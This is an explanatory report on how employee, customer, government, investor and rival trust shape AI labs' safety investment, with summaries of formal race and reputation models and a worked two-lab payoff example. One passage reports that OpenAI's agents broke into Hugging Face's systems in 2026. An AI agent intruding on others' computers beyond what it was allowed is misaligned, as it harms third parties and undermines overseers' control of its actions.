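# How staff trust and public trust constrain AI labs' spending on safety

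## What counts as safety investment and whose trust a lab needs

AI labs are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are ahead of competitors such as Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A lab that is ready to start pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model, can choose to wait for safety work. For example, it might wait six weeks while one team protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and another works on alignment, which means making models act as people intend. Anthropic's leaders chose to wait, and the company announced the delay in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

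How much a lab loses by waiting depends on how many months its models are ahead of its rivals'. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lab with a three-month lead waits six weeks while its rivals keep working, it loses about half of that lead.

Safety investment is whatever a lab gives up to reduce the risks of its models. One form is a safety slowdown, in which a lab deliberately delays or reduces the training, release or internal use of more capable models for safety reasons. Slowdowns are hard to identify because they are defined partly by the lab's reasons. If a lab starts a training run six weeks late because its chips were delayed, that is not a safety slowdown, even if its security team gets as much done in that time as it would have in a deliberate delay. Someone who doesn't know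 why the lab waited can't tell the two apart.

### Forms of safety investment

| What the lab gives up | What that costs | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (time on its chips) | Capability research, meaning research to make models more powerful, that the same chips could have run | Staff who share the chips; outsiders only if the lab publishes figures |
| Staff time | Salaries, and the other work these people could have done | Colleagues; outsiders can make a rough count from job titles and papers |
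| Delay | Part of the lead, and later sales of the new model | People who knew the original date |
| Restricted release | Sales to everyone the lab leaves out | Customers and rivals, once they know that the model exists |
| Forgone revenue | A contract or product that the lab turns down | The customer it refused; everybody, if the quarrel becomes public |

The forms of safety investment overlap, since a delay or a restricted release also costs revenue, and leaders pay for all of them from the same limited funds. Wang and Soni's *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) covers Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company issues before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and wrote that it must divide its money between computing power, expensive researchers and safety, with unclear returns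 on safety. Delay reduces a lab's revenue because its products age fast. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

Compute and staff time are also hard to classify, because much research serves both safety and capability. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that when Anthropic published the share of its research compute that went to safety, it counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. This is the cautious choice, and another lab could count the same work as safety research and report a larger share without changing how it used its compute.

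Senior staff can see most of these sacrifices, and outsiders can see very few. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world cannot currently see what goes on inside AI labs, and offers figures on the company's compute as a partial answer. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre training a new model looks from outside exactly like one answering questions about recipes. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's six weeks. It notes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins. The blogger still believes that something did move, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That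 risk gives outsiders more reason to believe the prospectus than an essay by a chief executive.

Amodei's remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access to a lab's systems and staff similar to an employee's. Embedded evaluators could check whether a lab follows the practices it claims to follow, Amodei argued in the September 2026 essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI made the same commitment. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also wants labs to rely on independent evaluators and advisers, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The industry commentator thezvi judges in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have so far fallen short of the full promise, because even a well-meaning lab has intellectual property to hide. Anthropic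 had earlier given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, and then redacted much of METR's report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and risked showing other labs how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

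### The audiences and what they can do

Internal trust is employees' belief that their leaders are competent, honest and will act on stated commitments. External trust is the same belief held by customers, the public, governments, investors or rival labs. Either can produce a trust constraint, a limit on leaders' choices that exists because some audience would penalize them if it lost trust in them. This requires the audience to be able to find out that leaders have let it down and to penalize them for it. Most audiences are much better able to do one than the other.

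Employees are the best informed of the groups whose trust a lab needs. Safety-minded staff can resign publicly, taking inside knowledge with them. After the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing the labs of "gambling with our lives", workers at several companies urged their top executives to pause, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. A new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, aims to help workers hold their companies to safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the effort, encouraged those who remain to ask how they can use the leverage they have by staying. Staff can also complain inside the company. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on which safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable.

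Other employees came for the research, the products or the shares. They too can leave, and slowing down gives some of them a reason to, because their projects wait while a rival's go ahead. Anthropic lists the loss of key staff among the risks to its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Losing an engineer who wanted to go faster hurts the company as much as losing one who wanted to go slower.

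Customers can switch supplier, and switching is getting cheaper. Yeni Şafak reports that the Chinese firm Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. However, customers see the model and its price but very little of how the lab made it. Voters see even less, and they influence labs through the politicians they elect and through local resistance to data centres. Anthropic lists that resistance as a threat to its supply of computing power.

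Governments have the widest range of penalties. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico, describes Anthropic's fear that officials who dislike its positions on safety and regulation could respond with investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in public procurement, and visa decisions that affect its employees. Anthropic has already lost the Pentagon's trust by refusing to let the military use its tools in certain offensive operations, after which the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The Commerce Department also restricted exports of two of its models for a time.

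Investors can punish a lab by selling their shares or declining to buy new ones, and they may do so after a disaster or if the lab falls behind. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton professor David Hsu says Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

A lab needs its rivals' trust because a joint slowdown requires each lab to believe that the others will do the same. The Irish Times reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a staff meeting in September 2026 that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. That offer has little value to a competitor who suspects that OpenAI would secretly keep training. Labs also share a reputation. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident with any company's model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation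 on the whole industry, so a careful lab can lose external trust because of another company's carelessness.

### Three reasons to invest in safety

A leader may invest in safety because they want the models to be safe, because some audience would punish a failure to invest, or because a safer product sells. Only pressure from an audience involves a trust constraint. The three motives are hard to tell apart from the outside because the same decision usually fits all of them.

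A leader might choose the six-week wait for fear that a hostile state will steal the weights. Another might doubt the danger but expect a dozen good researchers to resign, and a third might think that banks and hospitals will pay more for a model from a secure company. OpenAI's motives were just as unclear when it halted some of its training in the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Altman described the incident as the first security breach experienced "viscerally" and said that it forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. His account suggests conviction, but concern about staff or customers could also explain the pause. Employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were meeting at the time to discuss what to do, and a company whose agents attack other people's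 computers will have trouble selling agents.

The motives lead to different spending when circumstances change. A leader acting on conviction should keep funding safety work when nobody is watching and costs rise. A leader responding only to pressure would favour safety work that staff or the press can see, and would cut back once they lost interest. A leader with a commercial motive would spend on what buyers notice, such as reliable answers and fewer embarrassing failures, and would neglect dangers that customers don't expect to encounter. These are predictions about behaviour over time, so a single announcement can hardly show which motive is behind it.

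Amodei's own account deliberately mixes all three. Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top": it adopts responsible practices and lets market-like forces push other labs to copy them. When recruits tell Amodei that they chose Anthropic for some practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. Customers or the media sometimes have a similar effect. thezvi, who quotes the passage, cautions that candidates who want to seem a good cultural fit may name a practice that had little to do with their choice, which leads the rival to overestimate how much recruits care. A trust constraint can therefore change what a lab does even when it rests on a mistaken belief about an audience. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. thezvi accepts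 that it sometimes gives something up to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it does not, and that others have sometimes forced its decisions in ways that are hard to see.

### Why trust can push either way

Staff trust can support safety investment or weaken it. Staff who trust their leaders may accept a delay they would otherwise see as weakness, but they may also stop checking their leaders' decisions, which lets standards slip without anyone inside objecting. A slowdown can also raise trust among staff who asked for it and lower it among others whose work it delays.

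Outsiders disagree about how to read AI leaders' warnings. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that readings of Amodei's September essay ranged from a marketing ploy before the share sale to a demand that fell far short of what was necessary. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, had already accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that he was frightening the public to get rules that would suit Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown. This revived a charge that Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming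 Voters* (2026) calls "doom marketing", or advertising a product by saying how dangerous it is. A leader can believe in the danger and still profit from talking about it, so sincerity does not settle the charge.

Leaders also address audiences that want different things. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints, and the Tech Trenches blogger complains that the company presented the same delay as a risk before the share sale and as safety leadership afterwards. After a close reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded that Anthropic was playing down, for investors, its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If that is right, a leader's words to one audience are poor evidence of what the lab will do, and its spending is a better guide.

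### The lab as a single decision-maker

Much writing on AI competition relies on a unitary-actor model, which treats an organisation as one decision-maker with one set of goals and beliefs. Axios, for example, describes the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma in which all would be safer if they slowed together, but any lab that slows alone risks defeat. The model is partly right. In July 2026 the 1,171 lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort because, they wrote, each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, so the statement was not simply a staff protest against management. But the model cannot account for Coxon's resignation, employees who press their own executives to pause,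 or a leader who waits six weeks solely to keep a research team from walking out.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and each has limits. The theory is mostly formal models of competing labs or of leaders and staff. These models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as that leaders care only about profit and that researchers can quit, but real leaders may not fit the assumptions. Experiments can establish cause. If a researcher randomly assigns job seekers to read different descriptions of a lab's safety record and they apply at different rates, the descriptions caused the difference. However, hardly any of the participants will ever run a lab or turn down a real offer from one. Surveys record opinions. Anthropic cites polling in which 69% of Americans think the government does too little to regulate AI, but this doesn't show how many of them would change their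 vote or cancel a subscription over it. Company records show how a lab used its chips and staff, though the lab chooses the categories and leaves out the sensitive parts. Case reports of a resignation or a pause give the order of events and the reasons people offered at the time, but they can't show what the leaders would have done otherwise. Journalists also hear far more about researchers who quit than about those who stay and say nothing.

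## Models that treat each lab as one decision-maker

The simplest way to study how a lab decides on safety investment is a unitary-actor model, which gives each lab one payoff and works out how much it would spend on safety given its rivals' choices. This ignores anyone inside the lab who disagrees with its leaders, but it shows exactly when a lab would slow down and which assumption that result depends on. The earliest of these models include only competing labs. Some newer ones include users, journalists or business customers who can withdraw their trust, but mostly leave out the race between labs.

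### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written before OpenAI and Anthropic existed, models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between zero and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 succeeds with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

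A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e measures hostility between teams, or "enmity", from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability µ sets how much skill counts. When µ is large, teams usually differ a lot in skill, so cutting precautions rarely changes the winner. When µ is close to zero, cutting precautions decides the race, so every team skips them.

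The teams' choices settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The easiest case to solve is when none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team may know its budget and staff, for example, but not how hard the AI is to build. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. It also loses ε/n from the extra risk of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team chooses total safety.

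With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent, because each team is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose from the risk it adds by cutting precautions. Halving enmity eliminates the risk with two teams and reduces it to 60 percent with five.

Disaster becomes more likely when labs know more about capabilities. Suppose every lab's capability is public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can overtake only by dropping below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the labs. The runner-up therefore stays out of the contest as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader picks that level. A leader who is 0.2 ahead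 can maintain a safety level of only 0.2 against a rival with full enmity, but 0.4 against a rival with half the enmity. Averaged over all the leads that chance could produce, the two-lab race with µ = 1 and full enmity ends in disaster two times in three, compared with one in two when neither lab knows any capabilities. The figure is also two in three when each lab knows only its own capability, because weak labs then know that they are weak and take more risk.

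More information and more teams do not always make the race more dangerous. When enmity and µ are both low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capabilities than if each knows only its own. When µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others.

The closest equivalent to trust between labs in this model is enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it through shared technology, mergers and common aims. They add that keeping capabilities secret, which the model otherwise supports, can make it harder to build trust. The model includes no customers, voters or employees. Each team also chooses only once and never sees what the others did, which affects the result about information.

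### Race models from 2026

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change how fast they develop capability at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can arrive at any time, and the danger does not shrink as the gap widens. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at the smaller rate β with its rival's. Neither firm can make the threshold rise faster, so they can invest in safety only by delaying.

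The outcome depends on how dangerous a permanent race would be, which the two economists condense into one number, the effective hazard. It has two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms that start level at the threshold cannot keep pace with it for good. Either would earn more by racing forever, whatever the other did.
- Above (1 − g)α, endless racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that is ahead would gain by slowing to the threshold for a while even if its rival never slowed.
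- Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, with α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs for the effective hazard are 0.5 and 1. Between these cutoffs, both firms earn more by pacing together, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone, because each has to expect the other to respond. In this model, Altman's offer to slow down alongside rival labs has value if the effective hazard lies in this middle region and the rivals believe him.

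Faster progress on safety, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances at almost the firms' top speed. The firms in their model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they also counted the harm to everybody else.

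Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy can undermine pacing, which seems to contradict the 2013 result. When a firm can see its rival's models only after a delay of length L, the rival can race in secret and build a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone reacts. For part of the range of hazards, pacing survives only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that embedded evaluators could help by revealing progress before deployment. The two results differ because labs can use the information differently. In the one-shot race, a lab that learns a rival is close cuts precautions. In the continuing race, a lab can respond when it learns that a rival has cheated, and the prospect of that response deters cheating. Labs that release a model every few months and watch each other's releases look more like the second case, which favours openness. If a lab expected one coming model to decide the race,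 the 2013 result would apply better.

Labs also give up resources, as well as time, for safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn study firms that split their resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of getting there first but leaves less for safety. Spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of doom. Firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. Mergers, limits on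 resources and ways to bind firms to their promises can all improve outcomes in some environments.

#### The parts of the racing incentive

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) measures how much of the race comes from the prize and how much from labs ignoring the danger they create for each other. Three labs each put 5 percent of their compute into safety research, choose a fixed share for capability research, and use the rest to serve customers. The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates the engineering of machine learning to AI that outperforms top human experts at everything. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them own. One lab wins a commercial prize, and labs that finish early have better odds of winning it. The starting numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, with half of compute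 going to capability research, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan calls the figures illustrative.

Each lab faces a hurdle, which is how much an extra month of delay must cut the total danger before the lab will accept it. For N racing labs the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of what the industry is worth, and κ is how strongly early arrival improves a lab's odds. With three labs it comes to about 8.3 percent a month, made up as follows:

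- Impatience, or discounting, accounts for 0.25 points.
- Another 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds.
- The contest for the prize supplies the remaining 7.5 points.

A common rule chosen to maximise the three labs' joint value has a hurdle of only 0.25 percent. It would lengthen the takeoff period to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe to 6 percent.

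The contest's apparent dominance depends on how Gan set κ and on the order of the calculation. Gan chose κ so that the model would reproduce the assumption that labs put half their compute into research, so the contest's 7.5 points are whatever the other two parts could not explain. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after labs start counting all the danger they create closes only 39 percent. The average over the two orders is 65 percent, and it drops to 44 percent when the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75. In all these cases, neither the contest nor the uncounted danger alone produces a race as fast as the one Gan assumes.

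In Gan's model, outside scrutiny can also win a visible increase in safety spending but lose part of the benefit to extra speed. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and independent audits but sets no limit on speed. If audits raised every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the labs in the model would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule on research, the same safety share would cut the risk to 4 percent. The size of the increase in research is somewhat doubtful, though, because safety and research would together use all the compute and leave none for customers. The model's labs can do this because customer revenue does not enter their payoff, but real labs need that revenue.

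#### Who should give up compute for safety

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on a single regulated lab, gives customers a larger role. It examines whether extra compute for safety research should come from customer services or from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays new models, while taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also postpones the day when the system is finished and the compute used for research can go to customers. The better source therefore depends on how much compute customers would get at the end. In the baseline, customers are the better source if they would eventually receive more than 63.5 percent of the lab's compute. Below that, some of the safety compute should come from capability research.

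In Gan's model, early safety work that uses resources taken from serving customers reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, given a moderate limit on how much customers can lose. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. Cutting capability research helps more when it takes a large share of spending. In the 2026 accounts of one leading lab, which Gan cites, serving paying customers took no more than 27 percent of spending on compute. On those figures, taking resources from capability research would sacrifice less than taking them from customers.

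This calculation represents competition as a 12-month cap on how late any level of capability may arrive, rather than as a rival that can react to the lab. A related paper, Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, does the same. The cap stays fixed when the lab slows, so these papers can show a regulator how to use a given delay but not whether a rival would respond to the delay by speeding up.

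### Models with an outside audience

In the race models, a lab spends on safety because it fears a disaster or expects its rivals to reciprocate. Another group of models adds people outside the lab who can punish carelessness, but still treats each lab as one decision-maker.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users and developers who meet repeatedly. A developer can make an unsafe product or spend more to make a safe one, and an institution such as a regulator fines unsafe developers. A user can adopt every time, never adopt, or pay to check what the developer did and stop adopting if the product was unsafe. Trust here means only that users check less often, which is narrower than external trust. Over time, users and developers copy whichever strategies have the highest payoffs.

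In simulations by Bashir and colleagues, a developer earns 4 from each adoption, safety costs 0.5, and each pair of user and developer meets ten times. If users adopt without checking, a safe developer earns 3.5 a round and an unsafe one earns 4 minus the fine, so safety is more profitable only if the fine exceeds 0.5. If users check and stop using the product after the first bad experience, an unsafe developer earns 4 only once in ten rounds, or at most 0.4 a round. Safety is then more profitable even without a fine. But checking costs money, and once most products are safe, users are tempted to stop checking. They conclude that products end up both safe and widely used when fines exceed the cost of safety and users can still afford an occasional check. In a simulation with a fine of only 0.1, cheap checks were enough to make every developer safe. More expensive checks led to cycles of safe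 and unsafe behaviour, and at the highest price developers became unsafe and users stopped adopting the products.

Few users can inspect an AI lab themselves, but journalists can do some of the checking for them. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes et al., 2025) removes fines from the model and leaves only reputation. It opens with Google's AI search answers, which suggested putting glue on pizza in 2024 and which Google adjusted after the story spread. In the model, users can pay for a careful news source, which identifies safe developers correctly with probability q, or follow a free one that guesses at random.

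Suppose the careful source's coverage is right with probability q = 0.9, a user is worth 0.4 to a developer, and safety costs 0.1. If all users follow the careful source, a safe developer earns 0.26 and an unsafe one earns 0.04. If all users adopt blindly, the safe developer earns 0.30 and the unsafe one earns 0.40. In general, when all users follow the careful source, a developer earns more by being safe if (2q − 1) times the value of a user exceeds the cost of safety. At q = 0.5, coverage is no better than a coin toss, so reputation gives a developer no reason to be safe.

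Even when reputation works, its effect comes and goes in cycles. Careful coverage makes products safe, safe products make coverage seem a waste of money, users adopt products without checking them, and developers cut corners until users become careful again. In 38.6 percent of the starting conditions that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried, developers instead ended up making unsafe products that nobody used. Their model covers only harm to the person using the product, such as bad medical advice or a leaked conversation, so it is a poor guide to precautions that users never notice, such as protecting a model's weights. Outsiders also see so little of what labs spend on safety that q for that spending is probably much nearer to 0.5 than to 0.9.

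Business customers may be better placed to get a lab to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one company that provides a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice, the travel agency's reputation suffers. Tsoy assumes that the model provider suffers no direct loss of reputation and is not liable. The provider still invests in safety because a safer model saves the agencies money, so they will pay a higher fee for it.

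This gives the provider less incentive to invest than the agencies have. Fee negotiations pass only part of the benefit back to the provider, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The agencies tend to invest more than would be best, because each wants to look safer than its competitors. A provider with more customers has more reason to invest, because one improvement helps all of them. Minimum safety standards raise total investment, but very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market.

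The assumption about reputation limits what the model can show about labs like Anthropic or OpenAI, which sell products under their own names. Tsoy reports similar results when the provider is liable for accidents, but legal liability does not capture a loss of public trust. The model also leaves out catastrophic risk and deals with ordinary errors that more training data can reduce. For those errors, trust raises the provider's safety investment only through what its customers will pay.

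### A worked example with two labs

The race models leave out the audience whose trust a lab needs, and the models of trust leave out competition between labs. An invented example can combine the two. Labs A and B each decide whether to slow down or race for a market worth 100. If both slow down, there is no risk of disaster and they split the market, so each gets 50. If either races, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If only one races and there is no disaster, it gets 75 and the other gets 25, so on average they get 60 and 20. If both race, they split the market when there is no disaster, so each gets 40 on average.

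The next version of the model adds an audience that punishes a lab for racing. The penalty might be lost contracts, tighter regulation or departing staff, and it is measured in the same units as the market's value. Each cell gives A's average payoff, then B's.

| What the labs do | No penalty | Penalty of 15 | Penalty of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| A slows, B races | 20, 60 | 20, 45 | 20, 35 |
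| A races, B slows | 60, 20 | 45, 20 | 35, 20 |
| Both race | 40, 40 | 25, 25 | 15, 15 |
| Where the labs end up | Both race | Both slow or both race | Both slow |

With no penalty, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If B slows, A earns 60 by racing and 50 by slowing. If B races, A earns 40 by racing and 20 by slowing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B. Both labs therefore race and earn 40 each, when they could have earned 50 each by slowing.

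If the penalty is above 10, a lab does better by slowing when its rival slows, so two labs that trust each other to slow will both do it. Between 10 and 20, they can still get stuck racing, because slowing while the rival races loses a lab 20 before the penalty is counted. Public trust is not enough to make both labs slow in that range unless they also trust each other. Above 20, slowing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

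The penalty must be larger if outsiders might not notice a race. If they discover it only one time in four, the loss when they do must exceed 40 for joint slowing to be possible and 80 for it to be guaranteed. Outsiders cannot threaten a loss of 80 to a lab that would win at most 75, so in this case reputation alone cannot guarantee a slowdown. Better evidence about what labs are doing would help more than greater public anger.

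An audience can also punish the wrong thing. If investors lower the payoff of any lab that slows by 5, both thresholds rise by 5. If the public holds only A to its promises and lowers its payoff from racing by 25, A slows whatever B does. B then races, because racing gives it 60 and slowing gives it 50. A ends up with 20, and the risk of disaster is still 20 percent. A trust constraint that binds only the lab with a reputation for caution greatly lowers that lab's payoff and, in this example, makes nobody safer.

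Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the numbers. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, disputes the label and offers sliders on which readers can set their own probability of doom. The two-lab example is no longer a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of disaster passes one in three. At 40 percent, a lab that races alone earns 45 on average, less than the 50 it gets if both slow. Both labs will then slow without any penalty, provided each expects the other to do so. A lab that expects its rival to race will still race, since it earns 30 by racing and 15 by slowing. For leaders who believe the risk is this high, reassurance about their rivals matters more than public pressure.

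### What happens to a lab that slows alone

All these race models imply that a lab is usually worse off if it slows down alone, but they differ on how much this improves safety. Suppose two teams compete in the 2013 model with full enmity, µ = 1 and no information about capabilities. If both start at a safety level of one half and only one moves to total safety, that team's chance of winning falls from 50 to 12.5 percent. The probability of disaster falls only from 50 to about 44 percent, because the less careful team now usually wins.

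Gan's model lets rivals react. When one of three labs cuts its research share to the level a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. But the first lab holds back for the whole takeoff period, which is a much larger concession than a six-week delay. Gan's formula for the contest implies that finishing six weeks behind two level rivals would lower a lab's chance of winning the prize only from 33 to about 31 percent. The small drop makes it easier to believe that a leader would accept a short delay to keep the support of its staff or the public.

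The rival's reaction matters most in Fudenberg and Koh's game. In one of their examples, a firm with a small lead slows to the pace of safety until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows as well, both stay safe for good. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. That loss would deter a firm that only maximises profit from slowing, but not a leader who put even a modest value on safety for its own sake. Slowing alone is also profitable, at least briefly, when the hazard is above the upper cutoff.

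None of these models represents why a lab slowed, so they cannot include an audience that rewards a delay for safety work but not one caused by late chips. They treat reputation as a fine, a user's decision to leave, or a number the modeller picks, and nobody in them judges whether a chief executive is telling the truth. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people would play these games as the equations assume.

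Giving each lab a single payoff also leaves out disagreements among its staff. In the two-lab table, a penalty of 15 for racing could represent customers cancelling or researchers resigning, and the arithmetic is the same. But a model with one decision-maker per lab cannot represent how researchers who resign take their skills with them, sometimes to the rival, or how the colleagues who stay may be the ones who wanted to go faster.

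## Models in which staff and leaders want different things

Staff who disagree with a decision can argue, work less hard or leave, so leaders who are considering delaying a training run have to think about their staff as well as rival labs. Political scientists and economists have studied such disagreements since the 1960s, mostly in governments, ordinary firms and charities. Their models can all be used to study whether a lab will delay its next training run, and for how long.

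### Three ways to explain a delay

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison 1968) makes a classic argument against the unitary-actor model. It gives three different explanations of why the United States blockaded Cuba in October 1962 after finding Soviet nuclear missiles there. One uses the rational policy model, now usually called the rational actor model, which is a unitary-actor model in which the government picks the best available option. An analyst who uses it works backwards from an action to a goal that would make the action sensible. If a lab delays a run by six weeks, the analyst looks for a benefit, such as better protection for the AI model's weights, that is worth six weeks of the lab's lead.

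The organisational process model treats government action as the output of large organisations that follow standard procedures. Leaders can choose only among things these organisations already know how to do, and they rely on them for information. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred an air strike limited to the missiles. The Air Force told him that it could guarantee no more than 90 percent success, and its own plan involved as many as 500 flights. Allison found that its planners had never studied the limited strike in detail. They had classed the missiles as "mobile" and concluded that only extensive bombing would work. A week later, civilian experts worked out that moving the missiles would take six days, but by then Kennedy had chosen the blockade, partly on moral grounds.

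Leaders of a lab depend on similar estimates. If the security team has a tested procedure for protecting weights that takes six weeks, it will report that the job takes six weeks, and perhaps nobody will have worked out how to do it in two. The team that schedules the chips also has routines, and it may fill the idle chips with other capability research. The delay would then set back the lab's next model without moving any compute to safety.

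Even a direct order may change less than it seems to. Kennedy told the Navy to move the blockade closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time to think, and published accounts said the Navy complied. Allison concluded from the time and place of the first boarding that the ships had probably stayed on their original line, though he admitted his reconstruction was partly speculative.

In the bureaucratic politics model, decisions come out of bargaining among people with different jobs, powers and interests. Allison summarised part of this as "where you stand depends on where you sit", though he added that people also bring their own commitments to a job. The result is often something nobody proposed. A head of security might ask for twelve weeks, a head of research for none, and a finance chief for whatever reassures investors, and the lab might settle on six. An outsider could probably find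 a goal that would make six weeks the ideal choice, but the lab would have reached that number through bargaining.

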